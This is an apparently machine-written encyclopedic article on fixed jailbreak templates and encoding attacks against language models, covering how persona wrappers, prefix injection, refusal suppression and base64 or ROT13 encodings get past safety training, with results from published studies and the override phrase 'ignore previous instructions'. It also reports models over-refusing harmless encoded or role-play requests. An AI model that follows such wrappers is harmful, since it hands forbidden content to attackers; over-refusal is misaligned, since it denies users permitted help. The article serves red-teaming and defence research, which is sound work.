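# Fixed jailbreak templates and encoding attacks as baseline tests of language models

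## What a fixed jailbreak template is and where it came from

A fixed jailbreak template is a ready-made text or mechanical rewriting rule that someone applies to a forbidden request to try to get a language model to answer it. Some templates ask the model to play a character who has no rules. Others tell it to ignore its earlier instructions, or encode the request in a notation such as base64, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Hobbyists worked out many of these tricks in public around the end of 2022. Developers and outside testers have since collected them and run them against new models as a quick test of whether the models still refuse.

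### Language models and refusal

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developers start with pre-training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as weeks or months of computation in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns a broad range of information. In post-training, the developers train the model further on chosen examples, and reward some outputs and penalise others, until it behaves like an assistant.

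Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) illustrates its experiments with a mild example, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 refused to say which tools would cut down a stop sign. The model still had the information, but safety training had changed how it responded to the question, so someone might get an answer by asking differently.

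A jailbreak is an attack meant to get round the restrictions on what a model may output. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the system's main user and works only by sending it prompts. Red teaming is the wider practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The name comes from war games, where the red team plays the enemy.

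### Payload, encoding and template

Wei and colleagues write P for the prompt that a model ought to refuse and P′ for the modified prompt that the attacker actually sends. With a fixed template the step from one to the other is mechanical:

P′ = T(E(P))

P is the payload, the request to which the attacker wants an answer. E is an optional encoding, a rule that rewrites the payload in another notation; an attack without one just has E(P) = P. T is a template with a slot in it, which amounts to a constant text before the slot and a constant text after it (either may be empty). E and T are both wrappers, since they apply to any payload and leave what it asks for unchanged. A harmless request shows the forms:

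| Form | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| P, plain | How do I boil an egg? |
| E(P), in base64 | SG93IGRvIEkgYm9pbCBhbiBlZ2c/ |
| T(P), inside a persona template | You are Old Tom, a ship's cook who answers every question. The question is: How do I boil an egg? |
| T(E(P)), both together | You are Old Tom, a ship's cook who answers every question. The question is: SG93IGRvIEkgYm9pbCBhbiBlZ2c/ |

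A real persona wrapper is usually much longer than Old Tom's and includes an emphatic statement that its character has no rules to obey. It has the same structure, though, in that the question about the egg could be replaced with another without changing the rest of the text.

Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *h4rm3l*, built a small programming language for jailbreaks. An attack in that language is a program that chains together functions from strings to strings, such as a base64 conversion or a template with a constant prefix or suffix. They distinguish the attack, which is the program, from the prompt it produces for a particular request. This distinction lets a tester keep the wrapper fixed while varying the payload, or the reverse. By definition, a wrapper can be applied to any payload, but whether it works on many of them has to be tested.

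In the set-up of Wei and colleagues, the attacker sees only the model's text replies. The attacker cannot inspect the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and cannot edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's messages. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, do allow an attack to put its text in the system prompt and in invented earlier turns of the conversation. That access is realistic for a customer who uses the model through a programming interface rather than a chat window.

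An attack succeeds only if the reply answers the original request, P, and not merely P′. It fails if Old Tom only tells a sea story, or if the model misreads the base64 and answers a different question. Wei and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it was on topic for the original request, and they put replies that neither refused nor answered in a separate class. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge counts as having produced the forbidden content.

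### What stands between a request and its answer

A commercial chatbot is usually more than a model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it, which may include filters on inputs and outputs. These filters are often safety classifiers, separate models that screen text and can block it. A jailbreak may therefore have to get past an input classifier, the model's own safety training and an output classifier.

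Suppose that a provider, for reasons of its own, forbids all advice on eggs, and that a user sends Old Tom's base64 message. The input classifier gets it first. To stop the message, it has to detect a question about eggs in a string of letters and digits, or at least treat the string itself as suspicious. If the message goes through, the model must decode it to be of any use to the attacker, and even then it may refuse, because its safety training covered eggs. If the model answers after all, the answer goes to the output classifier, and there the encoding of the question no longer hides anything, since the instructions are in plain English. (They are not if the wrapper also asks for a reply in base64, as one version in the experiments of Wei and colleagues did.)

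Bengio and colleagues call this kind of stacking defence in depth. If one safeguard fails, another may hold. Stacking adds less when the layers fail on the same inputs, and NIST warns that a detection system's failures may correlate with those of the model it monitors. Some providers may add further checks, and Timm and colleagues recommend also screening the model's reasoning, the working text that many current models write before they answer.

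When a hosted service rejects a message, an outsider often cannot tell whether safety training or a filter stopped it. A test on a downloaded model without filters measures only safety training. Two success rates for the same wrapper may therefore reflect quite different defences.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A jailbreak template taken from a list is a static attack, meaning that its text is fixed before the test begins and does not change in response to the target's replies. In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly revises the text based on how the target or its defences respond.

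Timm and colleagues call an attack "dynamic", their word for adaptive, if it is changed repeatedly, using the target model's responses or internals as a guide, until something works on that specific model. An attack written with AI can still be static, for example if a second language model rewrites the request once and never sees the target's reply. An attack spread over several messages is also static if the later messages follow a script, such as a standard request for more detail that is sent whatever the model has said.

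A text produced by a search can therefore still serve as a static attack. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses role-play scenarios as static attacks for 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. The scenarios are in the style of PAIR, a method in which one model writes and refines jailbreaks against another. Some of the ready-made scenarios failed even on the undefended models, so the researchers generated new ones until they had successful attacks for more than 90% of the requests used in training. They then left the pool unchanged. Because all the searching took place against the undefended model, the attacks were not adapted to the defended one. The scenarios are not wrappers, since each is written for a single request and has no slot for another.

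Earlier work uses the word "adaptive" more loosely. Wei and colleagues report an "adaptive attack" that counts as successful on a request if any one of 28 attacks works. This is a useful measure of what someone could obtain by trying every attack on a list, but a poor guide to what an attacker could obtain by reading each refusal and rewriting the next attempt.

### From screenshots to test lists

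When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began to post screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 prominent participants in this activity in December 2022 and January 2023. They found them through online discussions and through other participants. The interviewees included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

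The activity did not yet have an agreed name. Participants most often called it "prompt engineering", and individuals offered "scrying", "alchemy" and "spellcasting". Inie and colleagues chose "LLM red teaming" (LLM stands for large language model) and characterised it as limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual and communal, with an "alchemist mindset" in which people mix things together without knowing why they work. The main motives were curiosity and amusement. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one participant said. Many were also worried about the harm such models might do. The finding that the activity is non-malicious may partly reflect who took part, because the researchers recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly and acknowledge that participants would have been unlikely to disclose anything illegal.

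Inie and colleagues' catalogue of 35 techniques already contains most of what a fixed test suite uses today, including Base64, ROT13 (a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet), "ignore previous instructions" and DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", the best-known persona wrapper. Participants knew that a prompt that worked one day might fail the next, because developers kept updating their models. One interviewee had heard that "ignore previous instructions" did nothing against Anthropic's model, and wondered whether it had worked only from early to late 2022. Inie and colleagues observe that particular techniques often go out of date sooner than the strategies behind them. In 2026, Timm and colleagues mostly adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because providers patch the exact texts that circulate widely.

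Most of the hobbyists kept no orderly record of what they had tried, only screenshots, private notes and a few blog posts. Someone had to collect the prompts before anyone could test with them systematically, and sharing sites collected some of them. One site, jailbreakchat.com, ranked its prompts both by users' votes and by a score of its own. In April 2023, Wei and colleagues took the top two prompts from each ranking and tested them in a controlled experiment alongside attacks they had designed themselves. Later testers could run the same four prompts again, word for word.

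### What testers mean by a baseline

A baseline here is a set of static attacks that a tester runs for reference. Its most obvious use is as a quick first test. The texts already exist, every model receives the same ones, and no search is necessary. Timm and colleagues left adaptive methods out of the first version of their standard largely because a search against a live target is feasible for a handful of prompts but would take too many resources across many attack variants and hundreds of requests. They add that adaptive search is most useful against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. A fixed test is therefore most informative when a model fails it. Bengio and colleagues list several older tricks, including requests in Morse code, and note that many leading models now resist most of them, so a model that still gives way to one is behind its peers.

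The same set can serve as a regression test, which software developers repeat after every change to make sure that an old fault has not come back. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes how to build such tests for language models. Testers first explore freely, then turn selected successful attacks into reproducible cases and add them to the permanent suite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) would require every new deployment to pass the full suite before release, and warns that a system which passes today may fail after a model upgrade. NIST notes that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment. Static attacks suit regression testing well because the attack stays the same, so if the result changes by more than the chance variation between runs, the cause must lie in the system or the judge.

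Researchers who propose a new attack need a baseline too, since a high success rate means little if existing attacks do as well on the same model. Doumbouya and colleagues, for instance, tested 60 attacks that their program had generated and 22 existing ones on the same six models. Wei and colleagues use the word "baseline" only for a control that sends each request with no wrapper. In their 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of 32 harmful prompts sent this way, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to none. Without the control, they could not have attributed the answers to a wrapper, because the model might have given them anyway.

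## Why wrappers can defeat safety training

Models often comply with a request inside a wrapper that they would refuse on its own, even though the wrapper doesn't change the request's meaning. Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Researchers still sort attacks this way, as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) does. Both explanations concern training, but Wei and colleagues could not see the training data or weights of the commercial models they studied, so they argued for them indirectly, by building attacks from each idea and then altering one part at a time.

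### Competing objectives

Training rewards a chatbot for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a wrapper can make them conflict, so that the chatbot can refuse only by disobeying an instruction or continuing the text implausibly.

One such wrapper is prefix injection, which tells the model to open its reply with a harmless-looking sentence and then go on to the payload. Suppose Old Tom's template required every answer to begin "Aye, the galley's open!" Wei and colleagues think this kind of attack works in two steps. First, the model writes the opening, because the instruction to do so is harmless in itself and post-training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Then the model generates each word based on all the text so far, including its own opening, and a refusal becomes unlikely because texts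 that begin with hearty agreement seldom go on to decline.

In refusal suppression, the wrapper sets rules for the reply, such as a ban on apologies, disclaimers and words that refusals usually contain. A model that follows these rules is less likely to start a refusal, and once it has started an answer, continuing is again more fluent than switching to a refusal. Persona wrappers such as DAN combine these effects by giving dense instructions for playing a character and asking for a reply that starts with the character's name.

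If this account is right, the exact wording should matter. Wei and colleagues tested this with ablations, which change one component and leave the rest alone. They replaced the injected opening with "Hello!", which commits the model to nothing. Out of 32 harmful prompts, successful attacks fell from seven to two on GPT-4 and from nine to one on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same test on Claude v1.3 was uninformative because prefix injection had never worked on it. They also inverted the refusal-suppression rules, for example by telling the model to consider apologising. Successes fell to zero on all three models, from eight on GPT-4, nine on GPT-3.5 Turbo and five on Claude. This result is firmer than the first, and it rules out the idea that any long list of rules would have distracted the model equally well.

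### Mismatched generalization

Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may learn to read a format in which it has never learned to refuse. Base64 is the standard example. Wei and colleagues think it likely that large models learn to read it during pre-training and that safety training includes no inputs as unnatural. Such a model would follow a harmful request in base64 that it would refuse in English.

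The same reasoning applies to ROT13, Morse code, Pig Latin, leetspeak (which swaps letters for similar-looking digits and symbols) and attacks that split a sensitive word into pieces. It also applies when the wording isn't disguised. A request for an answer in a data format such as JSON, or one placed among several unrelated tasks, may be just as unlike the examples used in safety training.

When both the request and the reply were in base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 of the 32 prompts. Encoding only the request produced three harmful answers, and encoding only the reply produced two. Wei and colleagues concluded that the encoded input matters more, but on GPT-4 that ranking depends on a single prompt. On Claude the ranking is reversed, with no harmful answers when only the request was encoded and one when only the reply was. A gap of one or two prompts means little here, since a bare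 base64 string with no instructions got five harmful answers from GPT-4, more than the version with instructions and an encoded request. The advantage of encoding both sides is much clearer, and it also appeared on Claude, which gave 12 harmful answers.

Mismatched generalization alone does not easily explain this. If only the unfamiliar input mattered, encoding the request should have been nearly enough. But in one printed transcript, GPT-4 decoded a request, wrote it out in English and then refused it. Plain words in the reply seem to bring the refusal back, and a reply in base64 never contains them. Wei and colleagues also conclude that what the model has already written influences whether it refuses, and they note that prefix injection exploits this too. So their best example of mismatched generalization appears to depend partly on their other explanation, competing objectives.

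*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) includes a category of "mixed attacks" for such cases. It links each of the two explanations to a region of the training data. Competing objectives belong to the region where helpful and harmful replies overlap, and mismatched generalization to the part of the pre-training text that the safety data never covered. The paper adds another weakness, lack of robustness, for harmful requests that safety training covered with too few examples, so that small changes to the wording get through. The taxonomy classifies attacks but does not test whether the explanations are true. It does help with leetspeak, which might count as either a new format or a small change to a familiar one.

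### The results of 2023

Wei and colleagues collected their main data between 26 April and 6 May 2023. The 32 curated prompts were a hard test for an attacker because they came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, which had informed the models' safety training. The researchers labelled every reply by hand. The table shows the share of these prompts that the models answered under each attack.

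| Attack (2023) | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Leetspeak | 9% | 0% | 6% |
| ROT13 | 16% | 3% | 6% |
| Base64, request and reply | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Persona: Evil Confidant | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Persona: Dev Mode v2 | 53% | 0% | 78% |
| Persona: Dev Mode with Rant | 50% | 9% | 97% |
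| Persona: AIM | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Base64, prefix injection and refusal suppression | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| The same three plus style rules | 69% | 84% | 3% |
| The same four plus a request for website content | 94% | 81% | 3% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The low scores for ROT13 and leetspeak have different causes. GPT-4 refused 84% of the leetspeak prompts, so it could evidently read them and its safety training still applied. It refused only 22% of the ROT13 prompts, but 62% of its replies to them were neither refusals nor harmful answers to the question. One model decoded a ROT13 question about unlicensed guns as one about unlicensed fonts and listed font websites. An encoding attack needs a format that the model can read well and that its safety training does not cover. Of these three encodings, base64 came closest for GPT-4 and Claude.

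Claude's results suggest that training can settle the conflict between competing objectives in favour of refusal, at least for a known family of attacks. Three of the four persona wrappers failed completely against Claude, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. As a side effect, Claude also failed to answer a harmless question about a unicorn when the question came inside two of the persona wrappers. The training did not protect Claude against the combined attacks, and the researchers concluded that training against particular attacks is not enough.

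They then ran the three strongest attacks on 317 more prompts generated by GPT-4, keeping only prompts that both GPT-4 and Claude refused without a wrapper. They did not look at these prompts until they had collected the data. The best single attack succeeded on 93% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude. The paper's headline figures, 96% and 100%, are higher than any single wrapper achieved because they combine the results of several attacks. At least one of the three attacks worked on 96% of the 317 prompts with GPT-4 (99% with Claude), and at least one of 28 attacks worked on every curated prompt. All of these figures are for models from early 2023.

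### Whether scale alone helps

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted base64 attacks because it could not read base64. It gave neither a refusal nor a harmful answer to 91% of the base64 prompts, and it could not answer the unicorn question in base64. The combined attacks failed on it for the same reason. Wei and colleagues concluded that some vulnerabilities appear only once a model is capable enough, and that scaling up would not fix either of the two problems they identified.

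For competing objectives, they point to the training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based. In simplified form, training maximises

R − βD + γL

where R is the reward for good replies, including safe ones, D measures how far the model has moved from its earlier self, and L measures how well it still predicts pre-training text. The weights β and γ set the balance. Even during safety training, then, the model gives up some safety to stay close to what it was, and a larger model trained on the same formula makes the same kind of trade. (The developer could change the weights, but that is a different remedy from scale.) For mismatched generalization, growth might even do harm, because each newly learned format is another one for safety training to cover. They remarked that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13 but that GPT-5 might.

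They derive from this the principle of "safety-capability parity", which holds that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode base64 cannot evaluate a base64 request that the model can follow. The principle is less persuasive for a filter that blocks anything that looks encoded. Such a filter needs little sophistication, but it also blocks people with legitimate uses for base64.

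Later work supports part of the prediction about capability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that more capable models lose less of their ability when they work through complex ciphers, largely because they decode them better. The range of usable formats therefore grows with capability. But the evidence on whether refusal grows with it is more favourable to larger models than Wei and colleagues expected.

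Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent twelve models 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates. Larger models appear to resist the wrappers better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the success rate of wrapped requests fell from 70.8% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters (individual weights) to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. The rate for the Llama models fell similarly, from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion.

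Larger models also resist plain requests better, however, and wrapping raised the success rate at every size. Pal compares the odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, wrapping raised the success rate from 1.8% to 12.6%, which multiplies the odds by about eight. For the smallest, it raised the rate from 11.8% to 70.8%, which multiplies them by about 18. Across all twelve models the factor lay between about 6 and 18, and Pal shows that mistakes by the automatic judge could account for most of the average difference between small and large models. Scale seems to reduce the success of plain requests more than it weakens the effect of wrapping.

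These numbers warrant some caution. Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and the large ones through hosted services, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of how each model was served. The attacks succeeded only 25.4% of the time against Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 41% of the time against the much larger Mixtral-8x7B. Earlier findings that Pal reviews disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable, and *JailBound* (2026), using a different attack, found that middle-sized models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series were more vulnerable than both smaller and larger models in the same series. Pal's templates also relied mainly on personas, persuasion and similar devices in readable language, so the results are much more informative about competing objectives than about encodings.

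The claim that scale *alone* will not help is hard to test on commercial models because their developers change the safety training as well as the size. The later results undermine any suggestion that the problem stays equally bad as models grow, but they are consistent with the narrower claim that size does not remove it.

### Signs of the two failures inside models

Open models let researchers look for the two failures directly. At each step, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its internal state. To find a direction in that space that corresponds to a concept, one can average the states for two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract:

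v = mean state on harmful prompts − mean state on harmless prompts

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, followed earlier work in computing this difference at two positions in the prompt. The difference at the last word of the user's request captures whether the model registers the request as harmful, and the difference just after the request, where the model is about to reply, captures whether it is set to refuse. These two directions are nearly independent in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so a model can register harm without preparing to refuse.

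Successful DAN prompts produced that pattern, with the harm signal staying high and the refusal signal dropping. With CodeAttack, which hides a request inside computer code, both signals dropped and the prompts looked much like harmless ones. This roughly fits the two explanations, since a persona should outweigh safety training even though the model still detects the harm, and an unfamiliar format should keep the model from detecting the harm at all. However, Chua and colleagues did not test base64 or ROT13, and the results for code may not carry over to them.

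Another attack in the same experiment, PAIR, which rewrites each request individually, fits this pattern less well. Its prompts lowered the harm signal but raised the refusal signal, and the model still answered. Evidently, an active refusal signal at the end of the prompt does not guarantee a refusal.

Chua and colleagues also measured the signals over the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reply. The harm-recognition signal returned while the model was writing the harmful answer, strongly for DAN and more weakly for CodeAttack. For DAN the refusal signal returned too, but Chua and colleagues judge that it came too late to stop the answer. This supports Wei and colleagues' claim that a model tends to continue an answer once it has begun. Chua and colleagues then trained the model so that the two signals rose together, and the average success rate of four attacks fell by a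 factor of 4.67. Because the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, the improvement does not conclusively show that the separation of the signals had caused the failures.

Researchers at Anthropic saw a similar momentum in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied a jailbreak that hid a dangerous word in the initials of other words. A preliminary follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the pressure to finish a sentence coherently kept the model complying in that case. In a failed jailbreak, the same pressure kept it refusing once it had written "I do not provide".

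The failed jailbreak also gives a reason for caution about mismatched generalization. It put spaces between the letters of the dangerous word, which the researchers had expected to make the model more likely to comply. Instead, the model refused more often. It even refused a harmless question about how to detect a bomb when "bomb" was spelled that way, though it answered the same question in normal spelling. Anthropic speculates that the spacing resembled jailbreaks in the model's training, but found no direct evidence of this. Strange formatting is therefore not enough by itself to evade safety training, and it can make refusal more likely.

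### One mechanism or several

If attacks work in different ways, a detector trained on some of them should perform poorly on the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods, including leetspeak and prefix injection, to 300 harmful prompts on five open models. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the attack will succeed. On new examples of the attack methods used in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two.

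The probes did much worse on attacks left out of their training. Kirch and colleagues held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn, and on four of the models the average accuracy was between 41% and 64%, often no better than guessing. Accuracy was 74% to 79% on Ministral-8B, which they describe as lacking explicit safety training. They infer that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. This goes further than the two categories proposed by Wei and colleagues, which would suggest that a probe should at least carry over between attacks of the same kind.

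Some attacks succeed far more often than others, so a probe may do well on familiar ones partly by recognising the attack and learning its usual success rate. That knowledge wouldn't help with an attack it has never seen. But Kirch and colleagues showed that their probes had also found something that affects behaviour. When they used the best type of probe to shift the models' internal states, compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41% on average, and a shift the other way cut it to 4.8%. These requests had no wrapper, so the probes must have learned more than how to recognise wrappers. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes couldn't detect.

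An earlier result suggests that such features do exist. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken jailbreaks of other classes. They took this as a sign of similar internal mechanisms. The two findings can both be true if different wrappers first disrupt different things, such as the recognition of harm or the choice of a first word, but all end up suppressing refusal. An intervention near the end of that process could then work against many attacks, while a probe trained to detect the early signs of one attack would miss attacks that begin differently.

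Attacks also carry over from one model to another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests against 20 open models and sampled ten replies to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. To measure how similar two models are, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, listed for each one the 100 others that each model represents most similarly, and calculated how much the two models' lists overlap. Among highly similar pairs, an attack's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on the other. Attacks also transferred strongly between some dissimilar pairs.

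Angell and colleagues next tried to make models more similar by training one to imitate another's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, using none of its replies to harmful ones. In one pair, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks that were strong on the imitator then succeeded more often on the model it had copied than attacks chosen using the imitator's original version. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely a failure of safety training to generalise.

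The experiment shows that a model's harmless behaviour carries information about where it is vulnerable, but not what the vulnerability is. Imitating the target changed only the copy, so it made the copy a better guide to the target. Two models that represent ordinary text in similar ways may also extend their safety training to unfamiliar text similarly, and so fail on the same formats. In that case, attacks would transfer between them even if mismatched generalization were the right explanation.

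## Encodings and ciphers: base64, ROT13, leetspeak and their relatives

Encoding attacks mostly use old, public notations. None of them involves a secret key, so anyone who recognises one can usually undo it.

### The transformations, worked on one word

Computers store letters as numbers. In ASCII, the standard code for English text, "C" is 67, "a" is 97 and "t" is 116. Each number fills one byte, or eight binary digits (bits), so "Cat" takes up 24 bits:

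01000011 01100001 01110100

Base64 regroups the same bits into sixes:

010000 110110 000101 110100

As ordinary numbers, these are 16, 54, 5 and 52. Six bits can express 64 values, and base64 has a character for each: capital letters for 0 to 25, small letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, then "+" and "/". "Cat" becomes "Q2F0". Three bytes always give four characters. If bytes are left over at the end, the encoder fills the gap with zeros and equals signs, so "Cats" becomes "Q2F0cw==". Wei and colleagues mistakenly say that base64 turns each byte into three characters, which would triple the length of a text. It actually adds about a third. The error doesn't affect their experiments, since the strings they print are ordinary base64.

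ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z, so "Cat" becomes "Png". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT13 twice restores the original text. ROT13 is one of 25 possible Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter by a fixed number of places.

Leetspeak has no single table of substitutions. With 4 for "a", "Cat" becomes "C4t", but the version Wei and colleagues tested would give "C@t". The result can also be ambiguous. "4 c4ts" could come from "4 cats" or the ungrammatical "a cats", and only the context favours one of them.

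| Transformation | "Cat" becomes | Can a program undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Q2F0 | Yes |
| Hexadecimal (each byte as two base-16 digits) | 43 61 74 | Yes |
| ROT13 | Png | Yes |
| Morse code | -.-. .- - | Yes, except for capitals |
| Lookalike Unicode letters | Cаt, with a Cyrillic "а" | Yes, with a table of lookalikes |
| Payload splitting | x = "C", y = "at"; read x + y | Yes, if it can follow the assembly instructions |
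| Leetspeak | C4t | Not always |
| Vowel removal | Ct | No: it could be cat, cot or cut |

In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) call such techniques orthographic because they manipulate the script, encoding or representation of words. Their examples also include transliteration, which writes a text in the script of another language. Attacks in this category differ greatly in how hard they are for a model to read.

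### What the model reads

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, and the model receives a number for each token rather than the letters themselves. A common word such as "Cat" may be a single token, while its base64 form, "Q2F0", may break into fragments unrelated to the word's meaning. To follow a request in base64, the model must have learned how such fragments correspond to ordinary text. ROT13 is easy for a person to decode by hand but awkward for a model, because the cipher replaces each letter separately and a token may cover several letters.

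Models get practice with these notations from text on the web. Base64 occurs in source code and email attachments, forum users have long hidden spoilers in ROT13, and leetspeak began as online slang. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested whether this exposure matters by inventing a cipher with a random substitution for each letter. The models of 2023 could not use it even after more than ten demonstrations. Yuan and colleagues note that, by contrast, other researchers had succeeded with made-up codes that replace whole words, which a model can apparently learn from an explanation in the prompt. Familiarity from pre-training therefore seemed to matter most for codes that work on single letters.

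### Three outcomes, and two reasons for a low score

When a model receives an encoded payload, it may fail to decode it, decode it and comply, or decode it and refuse. Only the second outcome is a success for the attacker. If the model decodes a share d of the payloads, and refuses a share r of those it has decoded, then

ASR = d × (1 − r)

A model that can decode only a tenth of the payloads and refuses none of those has an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, the same as a model that decodes all of them and refuses nine out of ten. Safety training protects only the second model. The first has a low ASR because it can't decode most of the payloads, so a more capable successor with the same safety training could have an ASR near 100%.

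In Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests, ROT13 attacks had low success rates because the models read ROT13 poorly, especially Claude v1.3. It refused only two of the 32 prompts, but 29 of its replies were neither refusals nor relevant answers, and it failed a harmless control question in ROT13. By contrast, Claude 2, the next major version, could read requests written as ASCII numbers in Yuan and colleagues' tests. It gave natural and relevant replies to 96% of them, and none of its replies were unsafe.

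Harmless control questions can help tell the two cases apart, but one isn't enough. Claude v1.3 also failed the control when both request and reply were in base64, yet it answered 12 of the 32 harmful prompts under the same wrapper. Testers can also measure decoding separately and drop the encodings that a model can't read. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports no ROT13 results because none of its open models could decode the cipher, and no base64 results for Llama-3.1-8B for the same reason. For two larger Qwen2.5 models that could read base64, about a fifth of the replies exceeded the paper's threshold for harmfulness.

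A model's misreading of an encoded prompt can also make an attack look stronger, depending on how the tester defines success. Rao and colleagues ran 55 hand-written jailbreaks on models no newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and ranked orthographic techniques second, behind a group that includes the DAN persona. But they counted an attack as successful if it diverted the model from an assigned task such as translation. A muddled reply to a string the model couldn't read could meet that test without giving an attacker anything useful. Their two automatic checks, a simple program and a GPT-4 judge, agreed on only about 61% of cases, so the ranking is weak evidence.

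### Refusing without reading

A model can refuse a request because the message looks odd, but the formula assumes that the model reads the request first. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They sent both sets to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first as plain text and then in lookalike letters, inside a template that announced the encoding. The table shows the share of requests that each model refused.

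| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, lookalike | Harmless, lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

When requests were written in lookalike letters, Llama refused practically all of them, including the harmless ones, while Qwen2.5 still distinguished fairly well between harmful and harmless requests. Poor reading doesn't explain the difference, because all four models could decode at least 88% of the lookalike text. The harmful requests alone don't reveal this difference. On those, all four models appear about equally safe, and Mistral appears far safer than it is in plain text.

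Zhang and colleagues then put unencoded text inside the same template. Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests, so the announcement alone caused most of its refusals. Qwen2.5 refused 12% in this condition and 33% when the letters were changed as well, so the strange characters mattered more for that model. A tester who compares only plain requests with requests that are both encoded and placed in the template would attribute both effects to the encoding.

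Results also varied by encoding. When requests were written in Unicode's mathematical bold letters, Llama refused 59% of the harmful ones and 41% of the harmless ones. Mistral couldn't read these letters and refused every request, harmful or harmless, so it would have scored as perfectly safe on a test with only harmful requests. None of the four models could read base64.

Reporting the difference between the two refusal rates, which Zhang and colleagues call the harm gap, addresses this problem and can reveal changes that the usual score misses. Between the first and last stages of Tülu's post-training, refusals of harmful lookalike requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change too small to be sure of. Refusals of harmless ones fell from 79% to 48%, so the model had become much better at telling the two apart. These are small models, and the results may not hold for the largest commercial ones.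 But for any model, a high refusal rate on encoded harmful requests doesn't by itself show that the model recognised the harm.

### Encoding the request, the reply or both

Kirch and colleagues reused the four base64 variants from Wei and colleagues (encoded request, encoded reply, both, and a string without instructions), along with ROT13, leetspeak and vowel removal.

Encoding the request, the reply or both tests different safeguards. An output classifier can still read the reply in plain English if only the request is encoded, and an input classifier can still read the request if only the reply is encoded. Encoding both hides the whole exchange from these classifiers.

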